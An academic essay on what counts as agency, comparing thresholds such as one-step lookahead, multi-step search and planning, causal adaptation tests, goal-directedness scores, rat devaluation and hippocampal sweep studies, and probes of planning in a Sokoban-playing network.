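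**One-step lookahead.** The third program uses a map to predict the charge at the next stop for each possible turn. It predicts 1 unit on the left and none on the right, so it goes left and finishes with 1. Dennett calls animals that test actions internally Popperian creatures, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said this allows our hypotheses to die in our stead. The test takes place in an "inner environment", which must contain information about the outside world but need not be a replica of it.

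Godfrey-Smith objects that Dennett sometimes defines Popperian creatures too broadly. If using experience to filter out some actions before trying them were enough, even an animal that could learn only associations would qualify. He argues that something inside the animal has to assess the consequences of its actions, and that it is not clear which animals besides humans can do this.

Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, treats the categories as deliberate caricatures with intermediate cases between them. A rudimentary Popperian creature, for instance, might rank its options by the immediate good or bad feeling each one arouses. Rats can learn to avoid a dangerous food after a single bad experience because they readily link its smell with sickness. Dennett regards this as a crude substitute for a model that is easy to trick. The step from cached values to lookahead may therefore have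 been gradual.

The argument about causes is a good reason to draw the line at one-step lookahead, because this is the first program in which a predicted consequence influences the choice. One-step lookahead is also enough to decide whether to walk or take the bus. The objection is that a one-step planner cannot value anything as a means, so it would never fetch Ann's key. It also gets less charge in the maze than the reflex does, so a program that meets a higher threshold does not always do better.

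**Multi-step search.** The fourth program considers all four routes, predicts charges of 1, 1, 0 and 5, and takes the best. It can choose the empty junction because of what lies beyond it. If choosing means is central to pursuing a goal, multi-step search is the natural threshold for agency. Carlsmith's concern about power also fits this threshold, because a system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to acquire power it could use only later.

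Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes a threshold of this kind for AI. To count as an agent, a system must measurably affect its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. Systems that meet these requirements can differ in degree along five dimensions. Bent wants researchers to stop using one word for systems that they cannot usefully compare. But the record requirement seems to exclude a chess program that stores nothing between moves, however many moves ahead it searches.

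A more general problem is that the number of steps depends on how one describes the actions. If the robot has a single routine called "go to the strong socket", the route through the maze takes one step. As *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out, picking up a glass involves many precise movements but may be one small part of cleaning a room. A modeller could therefore change whether a system counts as taking one step or several just by redescribing what it does.

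More search is not always better either, because delay can reduce the value of acting. In an example from the same textbook, an algorithm's answer improves as it computes, but the agent does best to act after about 2.5 units of time. After 4.3 units, it would have done better to act immediately on its first guess.

The fifth program can hold a plan over time. Suppose the strong socket has power only from noon. In the morning the program decides to go there at noon and stores the decision. The robot has 3 units of charge and needs 2 for the trip. When someone asks it to run an errand that would use 2 units, the program rejects the errand because only 1 unit would remain, and it does not reconsider where to be at noon.

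Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans like this, which are usually incomplete. According to the lecture summary in Lund University's *2016 Michael Bratman* (2016), such plans settle questions about the future, pose problems about means and filter the possible solutions. The traveller who books a train in spring has decided where she will be in July. She still has to work out how to pay for the hotel, and she can turn down a job that starts that week without reconsidering the whole year.

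Bratman's model in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* applies to agents like us, who have limited resources and need to coordinate. We cannot reconsider everything all the time, and people who rely on us need to know what we will do. Intentions should therefore have some stability, which Bratman describes as a rational resistance to reconsideration.

Bratman describes what planning does for agents like us, which does not show that all agents must plan, although one could argue that only an agent with a plan really pursues a distant future, since the plan guides what it does in the meantime. Requiring a plan would exclude a chess program that works out each move from scratch, and would imply that someone who decides on the spot to catch a bus is not exercising agency. Having a plan can also mean that an agent compares its options less when it acts. Bratman emphasises that people often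 leave an intention alone out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider it.

Of the five thresholds, one-step lookahead is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind, provided the system actually predicts the results of its options. The later programs can do much more, but they do it by predicting further ahead or by storing the resulting decisions.

Instead of choosing a single threshold, Chai and Railton describe agents by a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Each comes in degrees, which explains why the bacterium and the chess program are so hard to rank. Chai and Railton would call a robot vacuum cleaner a limited kind of agent if it learns a map of the room and switches itself on when it detects dust. But a profile does not show which capacities a system needs to steer outcomes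 rather than merely affect them. Someone could accept all seven scales and still hold that only expectation and decision-making matter for steering.

### When the planning happened elsewhere

The engineers could replace the robot's search with a look-up table that lists the best turn for every situation. For the small maze, the table would have only a few lines. For a maze with 30 doors, each either open or shut, it would need 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) entries for a robot at the entrance, and more for every other position. A planner would need only the state of the 30 doors, a map and a search procedure. Someone watching from outside would see both robots make the same moves.

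When Salamon proposed her account of agents as choosers, Vladimir Nesov replied that he saw no important distinction between an agent and a table or a jumble of wires. He suggested that an agent is a highly compressed representation of something equivalent to a look-up table.

Salamon's answer was that a chooser saves computation, so a designer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing by building one instead of a table. She also assumed that a system's inner workings matter only through what they make it do. That assumption would fail if each search drained the robot's battery, and the engineers might then prefer the table even though it took them years to fill in.

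Nesov is right that the table and the planner have the same inputs and outputs. Compression explains why planners are useful in complicated surroundings, but it does not distinguish planning from other ways of producing the same outputs. The rule "turn away from the light" also compresses a long table, and an agent can follow it without comparing anything. In the small maze, the search program plans even though it is probably longer than the table it would replace.

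Adlam and colleagues go further and argue that a system that selects the best action across many complex environments must in effect contain a model that predicts the outcome of each action. A stored table would be too large, and in unfamiliar situations the system could only interpolate between entries. This is convincing as a practical point, but success in many environments does not always require prediction. A robot that keeps its right side against the wall will get from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected, without using a map or predicting anything. It may take a very long route, so it is not a counterexample to the claim about *best* actions.

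Suppose engineers did build the complete table. The robot that uses it looks up its situation and makes the listed move. It compares no futures, so by the definition of planning it does not plan. The engineers did the comparing when they filled in the table. Carlsmith's standard would still count the robot as a planner, because anyone could predict its moves by treating it as one. This is reasonable for his purposes, since a table that reproduced every move of a power-seeking planner would be just as dangerous. But an explanation of why the robot's moves serve a goal has to mention the engineers.

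That answer depends on how the table was made. If coin tosses filled in a second robot's table and every entry happened to match the first, the two robots would be physically alike, but only the first would owe its success to planning. Anyone who calls the first robot an agent because of how its table was made must deny that agency depends only on how a system works now. It seems simpler to say that neither robot plans, and that the engineers' planning still has effects through the first one, as a person's decision has effects through a letter.

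### Habits and imitators

A commuter who once compared three routes to work may now drive the best one while thinking about other things. Her habit works like a lookup table, but she created it by comparing the routes, and she can compare them again if she has reason to. So it makes sense to count the drive as an exercise of her agency over a longer period, even though she plans nothing that morning. The same is true of the traveller who boards the train in July.

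A habit or instinct can count as a product of planning only if a planner contributed to it, so the rat's lever-pressing is harder to justify in this way. If the rat learned purely by trial and error, it never compared predicted outcomes. The same is true of a weaverbird building its nest. Dennett compares that nest with one that a child makes by copying the bird's every step. The two nests could be identical, but he thinks the processes in the two brains might have very little in common. The bird relies on a set of routines that work together, and these evolved by natural selection, which involves no prediction of how a variation will turn out.

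Imitators complicate the view that an agent must plan, because they may learn from planners without planning themselves. A beginner may copy a grandmaster's opening without understanding it, and a language model learns from text by people who had aims and plans. One answer is that imitation transmits agency automatically. If agents are defined as mechanisms through which possible futures influence the present, then an accurate model of an agent is also an agent, because its outputs depend on the futures the original agent considered. On this view, the model counts as an agent whether it is used to help the original agent, to oppose it or for an unrelated purpose.

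This argument makes agency far too common. A railway timetable also depends on futures that its planners compared, and it changes what thousands of people do. A printed record of a chess game depends on futures that the players compared. A definition that counts these as agents fails in the same way as one that counts stones. The mistake is to equate containing the result of a comparison with making one.

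An imitator more plausibly plans when it has to handle something new. To predict how a chess program will respond in an unrecorded position, an imitator may have to work through the possible moves. The imitator then compares the moves itself, even though the preferences belong to the program it imitates. Chai and Railton report progress on agents that use language models to reason and plan, but consider it an open question how far these models can support genuine reasoning about what would happen if things were different.

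Comparing futures is only part of planning, because a planner also acts on the comparison. An imitator that works out a winning move only to report what a chess program would do is not yet playing chess. But if someone connects its output to a board, the same computation will select the moves.

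## Whether response to changed consequences marks the line

A stone and a planner can have the same effect on what happens next, but only the planner would have acted differently if its actions had different consequences. Based on this difference, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The adaptation test checks whether a system meets this definition.

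For example, a firm sets the price that brings it the most profit. If its customers began to care more about price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different amount. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe works as well as a plug that an engineer designed, but the rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

The test requires experiments, because a record of what a system did in one setting does not show what it would do in another. Kenton and colleagues criticise *Agents and Devices* on this point. A method that considers only actual behaviour may count the rock as an agent, since something with the goal of blocking the pipe would also block it.

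### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1.

A causal graph shows such a situation as variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. An intervention sets a variable from outside and lets the effects follow, much as McCarthy and Hayes replaced one part's signals with others. For example, someone who lifts the mouse into the left-hand square intervenes on its position.

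Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value given its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. The mechanism for getting the cheese includes how often the cheese is on each side. Kenton and colleagues add the mechanisms to the graph as variables, so an experimenter can intervene on them too.

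The difference is clearest if the mouse runs many trials. Lifting it into the left-hand square once changes its position on that trial but gives it no reason to choose differently on the next. Changing the ice for every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change and revise its policy.

Let *p* be the probability that the mouse moves as intended and *q* the probability that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

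*pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.*

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

| *p* (ice) | *q* (cheese) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
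| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the third row, the ice usually carries the mouse to the side it did not choose, so the mouse should set off to the left to reach cheese on the right. A mouse that headed for the cheese's usual place would get this wrong.

Choosing right improves the mouse's chances by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so the best choice changes only when *p* or *q* crosses one half. If someone put down sand that raised *p* to 0.95, the mouse should still go right. An experimenter therefore has to change which action is best before treating a lack of response as evidence.

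### How the algorithm finds a decision

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm checks whether one mechanism responds when another is varied and all other mechanisms are held fixed. The mouse's policy responds to changes in the mechanism for the ice and in the mechanism for the cheese, so the algorithm draws an arrow from each of them to the policy.

The algorithm then cuts links in the graph to find out why the policy responds. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in this graph, so the algorithm labels it as the mouse's utility, or what the mouse values for its own sake.

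Suppose a conveyor belt carries the mouse to a square that doesn't depend on its choice. If the mouse stops adjusting its policy to where the cheese is, its earlier adjustments depended on what its choices led to. The algorithm then labels the choice a decision.

The conveyor belt matters because some things respond to changes, but not for the sake of the consequences. If a plumber widens a pipe that has a squeezed sponge in it, the sponge expands and still blocks the pipe. It would expand just as much if the water were off and blocking the pipe achieved nothing, so it only looks like it is adapting. The rock doesn't respond to the wider pipe at all.

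Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct graph, but only under demanding assumptions. Agents must know about every change, always choose the best response, and settle ties by a fixed rule. Experimenters must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. A real mouse that fails to respond may not have noticed the change, or may be bad at working out how to respond.

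The proof also assumes that only decisions respond in the way the conveyor belt tests for, so it cannot show that everything that responds this way should count as an agent. The algorithm can also miscount agents. For example, it counts a person and a robot assistant as one agent if they have exactly the same goal.

### Who adapts, and over what time

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

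Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same way. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. They think this shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Natural selection raises the same issue over a longer time. *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest, so a single bacterium's swimming does not seem to depend on whether it leads to food. But if swimming this way made bacteria starve, variants that swam differently would take over over generations. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues treat such differences as a matter of degree and suggest measuring how quickly and how effectively a system adapts.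 They contrast a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold with a species that evolves warmer fur.

Including the creation process makes the test too easy to pass. If people's knees bent the other way, carpenters would make different chairs, so a chair together with its carpenter passes, even though only the carpenter adapts. It seems better to attribute the adaptation to whatever changes in response. By this standard, the thermostat and the chair are products of adaptation but do not themselves adapt. The robot with the look-up table is similar because its engineers did the comparing.

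| System | Changed consequence | Does the system itself respond? | What else would respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | the pipe is wider | no | nothing |
| Thermostat | the heater cools the room | no | its designers |
| Bacterium | the chemical it swims towards is not food | apparently not | natural selection, over generations |
| Rat acting from habit | the lever no longer gives pellets | yes, after enough wasted presses | natural selection, over generations |
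| Traveller | the railway cancels her train | yes, when she hears about it | nothing needed |

In *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) answers how long an observer must wait for a learning system to respond to changed consequences by modelling the system round by round. One example is a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. After each round, it updates its policy based on its choice and the reward. The reward rates affect the policy only through the rewards the program has already received. Once learning has settled down, a modeller can leave out the individual rounds and draw an arrow straight from the reward rates to the policy.

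Such an arrow summarises many rounds of ordinary trial and error, though it may look as if future rewards were influencing present choices. It is accurate only over a period long enough for the program to learn, so someone who changed the reward rates and watched a single round would see no adaptation.

Whether a network can adapt after training also depends on what counts as its input. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text descriptions of small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs, without any retraining.

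The useless key still had some effect on the model. In the maze without a door, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. So the model was sensitive to what the key was good for, but keys also seem to have attracted it for their own sake.

The adaptation test needs an experimenter to specify which system is under test, what counts as a change in its circumstances, and how long it has to respond. Without those choices, one could argue that the network never adapted, because it had a single fixed policy of fetching keys when there are doors. One could say the same about a person. If Ann's whole history counts as her input, a single fixed rule could cover everything she will ever do. Even a training process is a fixed procedure for turning data into a policy. Kenton and colleagues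 also acknowledge that the choice of variables affects what their algorithm labels as a decision.

### When several parts adapt together

Sometimes the system that adapts is larger than any of the agents in it. In an actor-critic program, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's goal is an accurate prediction and the actor's is a high rating, so neither has reward as its goal. Yet if someone changes which actions bring rewards, the critic's predictions shift and the actor's choices follow. Kenton and colleagues find two agents here, but suggest that a coarser description with one agent is also accurate.

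*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that this is right for a program that makes a single choice. The actor and critic together behave as one agent that maximises reward. The paper also simulates five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on pollution levels. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the error by 89% when the median voter's choice won, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. Whether a group adapts like an agent can therefore depend on how it combines its members' choices.

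Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that anything is trivially an agent, because whatever a system does is optimal if it is indifferent between all outcomes. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts. They prove that, under certain conditions, parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything cannot make up a non-trivial agent, so combining stones into a wall does not create one.

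But this requirement is too weak to exclude the sponge, which behaves differently in narrow and wide pipes and is trivially optimal if it is indifferent to everything. Excluding the sponge still requires a test like the conveyor belt, which shows whether the response depends on what the behaviour achieves.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead propose a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They take the idea from Dennett, who holds that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

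The observer first needs to know what pursuing the goal would look like. Let *U* be the value of an outcome according to the goal, and let *β* be a number that stands for how reliably the system pursues it. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action *d* in situation *s* is

*π(d|s) = exp(β E[U|d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U|d′, s]),*

where *E[U|d, s]* is the expected value of the action and the sum runs over all available actions *d′*. This is the same kind of exponential weighting that Todorov uses, with all actions equally likely to begin with. If *β* is 0, the system acts at random. A large *β* means that it almost always takes the best action, and a negative one means that it works against the goal. The name "maximum entropy" refers to the fact that, of all the policies that achieve the goal to a given degree, this one is the most random. It therefore assumes as little as possible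 about the system beyond its goal.

With *n* available actions, the score is

*max E[ln π(d|s) − ln(1/n)],*

where the average *E* is over what the system actually does and the maximum is over all values of *β*.

Consider a mouse on a floor without ice. It sees the cheese on its left or right, each half the time, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, which requires exp(2*β*) = 4, or *β* = 0.69. The score is then

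*0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.*

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always went away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since that behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

They tried the measure on a simulated agent that has to reach a goal along a windy cliff edge. As the chance of a random move rose from 10% to 50%, the score fell from 2.4 to 0.2. For agents that always acted optimally, the score fell from 37.8 when the goal was a single square to 16.8 when it covered three, then rose slightly to 18.9 when it covered four. An easy goal generally gives a lower score because a system is more likely to reach it by chance. The score therefore measures the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, so a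 low score does not show that the system has no goal.

The measure's main weakness is that it depends only on behaviour in situations that actually arise. A mouse that always turns right scores 0 in the example above, because half the time this takes it away from the cheese. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score the full 0.69, as would a mouse that was really after the cheese. The adaptation test would tell the two mice apart by moving the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their measure to behaviour under interventions might solve this.

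The score also depends on which options and goals the observer considers. The rock scores 0 if the observer gives it only one option, but 0.69 for blocking the pipe if the observer gives it two, blocking the pipe or not. Any system that acts predictably gets the highest score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so the goal has to concern something beyond those actions. If the observer does not think of the system's real goal, the score may be misleadingly low. The score may also be impractical to calculate in complicated environments.

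MacDermott and colleagues object in turn that Kenton and colleagues' graphs can represent the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only if the graph includes them. Repeated trials partly answer this objection, because they let the experimenter separate what varies within a trial from the rules that hold across trials.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measure with some odd cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, moving at random is an optimal way to reach the black hole. The score is 0 when no action makes a difference to the goal, but they point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score. This is not a serious problem if the score measures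 evidence, since nothing the mouse does in these cases could reveal what it wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to specify goals is harder to answer. A mouse that walks to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could offer it other food or feed it beforehand, and each experiment would rule out some possibilities, but many goals would still fit all the experiments already done. They add that a second mouse makes the problem much harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do. The calculations needed grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

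### Adapting without planning

A system can pass the adaptation test without planning. Suppose the strong socket in the robot's maze loses its power. The robot that learns from past results has a score of 3.75 for turning right at the entrance and, say, 0.75 for turning left. Each wasted trip halves the score for turning right, to 1.88, then 0.94, then 0.47. On the fourth run the robot turns left and gets 1 unit of charge from the weak socket, having adapted to the changed consequences without predicting any of them.

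The robot that searches for the best route would turn left on its first run if someone corrected its map. With the old map, it would plan a trip to the dead socket every time. This does not count against this robot under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which considers only changes that a system can find out about. But the first robot shows that sensitivity to consequences is enough to meet that definition.

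A stricter test would be to tell the system about a change and observe what it does before it experiences any new results. The robot with stored scores would fail, because only new results can change its scores. Psychologists do something similar with rats when they make a food unappealing and then check whether the rats still press a lever for it. Theorems such as those in *General agents contain world models* (2025) also link success at a wide range of goals to having a model of the world.

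Even the stricter test would not prove that a system plans, since a lookup table with an entry for every possible map would also pass it. But such a table is practical only for a small maze, so a robot that responds correctly to each new map of a large maze is more plausibly working out its route.

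## Whether planning can be found inside a system

Setting the threshold for agency at planning is useful only if researchers can tell planning from a good reflex. They cannot do this from behaviour alone, since a large enough lookup table could imitate any planner, but a well-designed experiment can rule out simpler explanations. Researchers can also record a system's internal activity before it acts and, in artificial networks, change that activity to see how it affects what the system does.

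### Making the food unattractive

The standard test for animals is outcome devaluation. The review *Investigating habits* traces it to the psychologists Adams, Dickinson and Balleine, who wanted to know whether a trained animal expects a particular reward or just responds to its surroundings.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the three stages of the test in rats. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then give it pellets without any pressing, followed by an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days and still likes the pellets. Finally, both groups can press the lever again, but no pellets come out.

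The last detail is essential. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat with only a cached value could learn from each nasty pellet to press less. Without pellets, both groups have had the same experience of pressing. The first group has a reason to press less only if it connects pressing with the pellet and takes into account what the pellet is now worth:

*value of pressing = P(pellet | press) × v(pellet).*

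Suppose one press in ten brings a pellet, and a pellet is worth 5 to the rat, so pressing is worth 0.5. If sickness lowers the pellet's worth to −2, recalculating the value of pressing gives −0.2 at once. A cached value would stay at 0.5 until the rat pressed again and tasted a pellet.

Moderately trained rats usually press less, and psychologists call their pressing goal-directed. After long training, pressing becomes a habit for many rats, and they press as much as before even though they would refuse the pellet if offered it.

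Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, showed the change from goal-directed action to habit in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After learning to press, some mice trained for two days and others for seven on a schedule that rewarded presses at irregular intervals, 30 seconds apart on average. Each mouse then took two tests, one after drinking as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for and one after drinking the other flavour. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while the mice with more training pressed about equally in both tests.

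The researchers then inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that habits depend on, and the heavily trained mice became sensitive to devaluation again. So training had not erased what they knew about the lever. Bouton reaches the same conclusion from experiments in which an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings made habitual rats goal-directed again. If the threshold for agency is set at planning, the same animal can therefore cross it in both directions.

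No fixed amount of practice creates a habit. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough, yet rats in one of his experiments were still goal-directed after about 1,054. These rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing, and half the tones brought no pellet. Other rats earned the same total number of pellets, but with at least one during every tone, and they formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. But when the signal was a lever sliding into the cage instead of a tone, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was certain.

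Other training schedules give different results again. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that were insensitive after two and eight sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31. Early in training, the rats did not yet favour the lever they had trained with over an unfamiliar one, so their insensitivity at that stage was not an established habit.

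An animal can also fail the test because of a flaw in the experiment. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the procedure does not make the outcome unattractive enough, goal-directed actions look like habits, because an animal that still likes the food has a reason to keep working for it.

Passing the test is good evidence that an animal predicts one step ahead, but not that it compares possible futures. A rat might press the lever in proportion to how much it likes the outcome it expects, without considering other actions. It might also press less because the lever reminds it of the pellet, which reminds it of being sick. Researchers have looked in the brain for evidence of whether animals consider several futures.

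### Paths ahead of a rat

At a fork in a maze, rats sometimes stop and look back and forth. Psychologists in the 1930s called this behaviour "vicarious trial and error", implying that the rat was thinking about the future (Redish, 2016, *Vicarious trial and error*). They had no way to check whether it was.

Neuroscientists can now check for something close to planning inside an animal's brain. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording many of these cells at once, a researcher can decode a rat's location. Sometimes the decoded location differs from the rat's actual one. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, found that when rats were making a decision in a T-shaped maze, the decoded location swept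 ahead of them, first down one path and then the other.

A maze with two arms leaves few paths to represent, so Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, used an open arena two metres across, with 36 wells that could hold liquid chocolate. Four rats alternated between searching for chocolate in an unknown well and returning to a "home" well, which changed only from one day to the next. For the first 19 trials of each day, every trip home started from a new place.

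The researchers recorded up to 250 cells at once. When a rat paused, its place cells often ran through a path across the arena in about a tenth of a second. Sequences that began away from the home well ended at it more often than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This held even when the rat had never made that trip before, so a stored recording of an earlier trip could not easily explain the match.

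These sequences do not show that the rat compared routes. It may already have decided to go home, and the cells may have represented that decision. In an open arena, a rat that knows where home is can also head straight there without searching for a route. Pfeiffer and Foster note that nobody knew whether the sequences could find the best way around barriers.

Sweeps occur even when a rat has nothing to decide, although sweeps down both arms of a maze look more like comparison. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded 16 rats as they looked for scattered food in an open arena. The position decoded from their brain activity swept outwards about eight times a second, alternating between roughly 24 degrees left and 24 degrees right of the head's direction. Sweeps reached places the rats had never visited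 and could not get to, and they continued during dreaming sleep. At a fork, a regular left-right scan would run down each arm in turn, whether or not the rat was deliberating. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) had found that representations of two upcoming paths alternated at this same rate. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation became stronger near the decision point but did not appear to control which path the rat chose.

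The sweeps sometimes favour a goal rather than scanning neutrally. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed 137,651 sweeps from five rats in a maze of platforms. A rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring ones rose, then stepped onto one of them. The sweeps tended to point towards the remembered goal even when the rat was moving away from it, and did so more strongly before correct choices than before mistakes.

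Yu and colleagues regard this as evidence of planning. But during the wait, the rat did not know which two platforms would rise, so it cannot have been using the sweeps to compare them. The direction of the sweeps also did not correlate with the direction the rat moved next. A sense of where the goal is would explain these results, and it would help a rat choose well once the platforms appeared.

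Findings also differ on whether the sequences predict choices. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* reports that sequences that occur while rats eat predict which way they will go later. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes a study in which the sequences did not predict the rat's later choices, but represented places where it had previously found rewards or that it had not visited recently. These sequences may help preserve memories or prepare for later decisions.

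It is also hard to say what planning predicts. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, one rat's place cells twice fired in a sequence representing a path up the arm of the maze where it could get a shock, and the rat then chose the safe arm. The study cites this as a reason to doubt that such sequences plan routes, especially since most of them occurred at the reward site rather than at the fork. But a planner that compares two arms has to represent the one it rejects. If a sequence along either arm counts as evidence for planning, no sequence could count against it.

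A better prediction is that the activity should increase when planning is more useful. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports this in people. Before a choice, rapid sequences of possible paths became stronger when planning would help more. After the choice, the sequences favoured paths that the person had taken less often recently, which Wimmer and colleagues interpret as a distinct signal for preserving memories. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) reports that in rats, forward sweeps into the arms of a maze appear early in learning and fade as the choice becomes habitual, much as sensitivity to devaluation does.

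None of these recordings shows that the sequences cause the choice. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) found that rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately when the location of a reward kept changing. But such damage removes memories of places as well as the sequences. Animals can also take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus, as the title of *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* indicates. An ideal experiment would change only which path a sequence represents. Causation has been hard to test because, as *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* explains, an animal's history and intentions affect both what it replays and what it does.

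### A plan in a puzzle-playing network

An experimenter can make this kind of change in an artificial network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can trap a box permanently, so it helps to think ahead. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but it could run three rounds of internal computation before each move.

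Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They looked for evidence of each part.

To find plans, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict particular information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would be pushed off the square and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the information was already in the network rather than computed by the probes. Plotted on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

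The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and sometimes a longer route that worked replaced one that led nowhere. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves, its plans became more accurate predictions of what it later did. The network began to solve more puzzles with this extra time at about the point in training when the probes could read its plans clearly.

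For the last part, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added activity that stood for "never" to the squares on the short route, and activity for the right direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a trial as a success if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rate for changes in each of the network's three layers, with the rate for random changes of similar size in brackets.

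| Route that the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 95% (34%) | 90% (30%) | 99% (28%) |
| A box's | 56% (32%) | 73% (31%) | 81% (4%) |

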